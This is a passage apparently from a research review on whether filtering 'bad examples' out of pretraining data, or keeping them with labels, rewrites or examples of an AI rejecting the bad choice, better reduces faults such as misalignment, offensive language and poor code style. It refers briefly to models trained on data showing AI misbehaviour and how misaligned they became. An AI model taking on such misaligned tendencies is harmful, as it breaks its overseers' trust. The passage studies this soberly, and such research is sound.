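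That explanation fits the figures, but no experiment has tested it in isolation, and one result is a reason for caution. The model with bad examples throughout became much less misaligned early in midtraining, before any post-training, although the share of bad examples in its data hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. They pretrained only one such model, so it would be worth repeating the run before anyone deliberately adds bad examples to a corpus.

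The kind of fault also matters. Li's results support O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that bad examples can help a model control its tendencies. These results are a reason to be careful about filtering out offensive language, but not a reason to keep technical instructions for weapons.

In these experiments, removing bad text was rarely the best way to correct faults of behaviour. It worked best only for code style, where a model can learn the rules from good examples alone. For other faults, it worked better to keep the bad text and give the model some way to tell it apart, such as a label, a rewritten version, an example of an AI rejecting the bad choice, or later preference training. Post-training was more effective with the right pretraining data than with a merely clean corpus, so measuring a filter's effect only on the base model can be misleading about the finished model.
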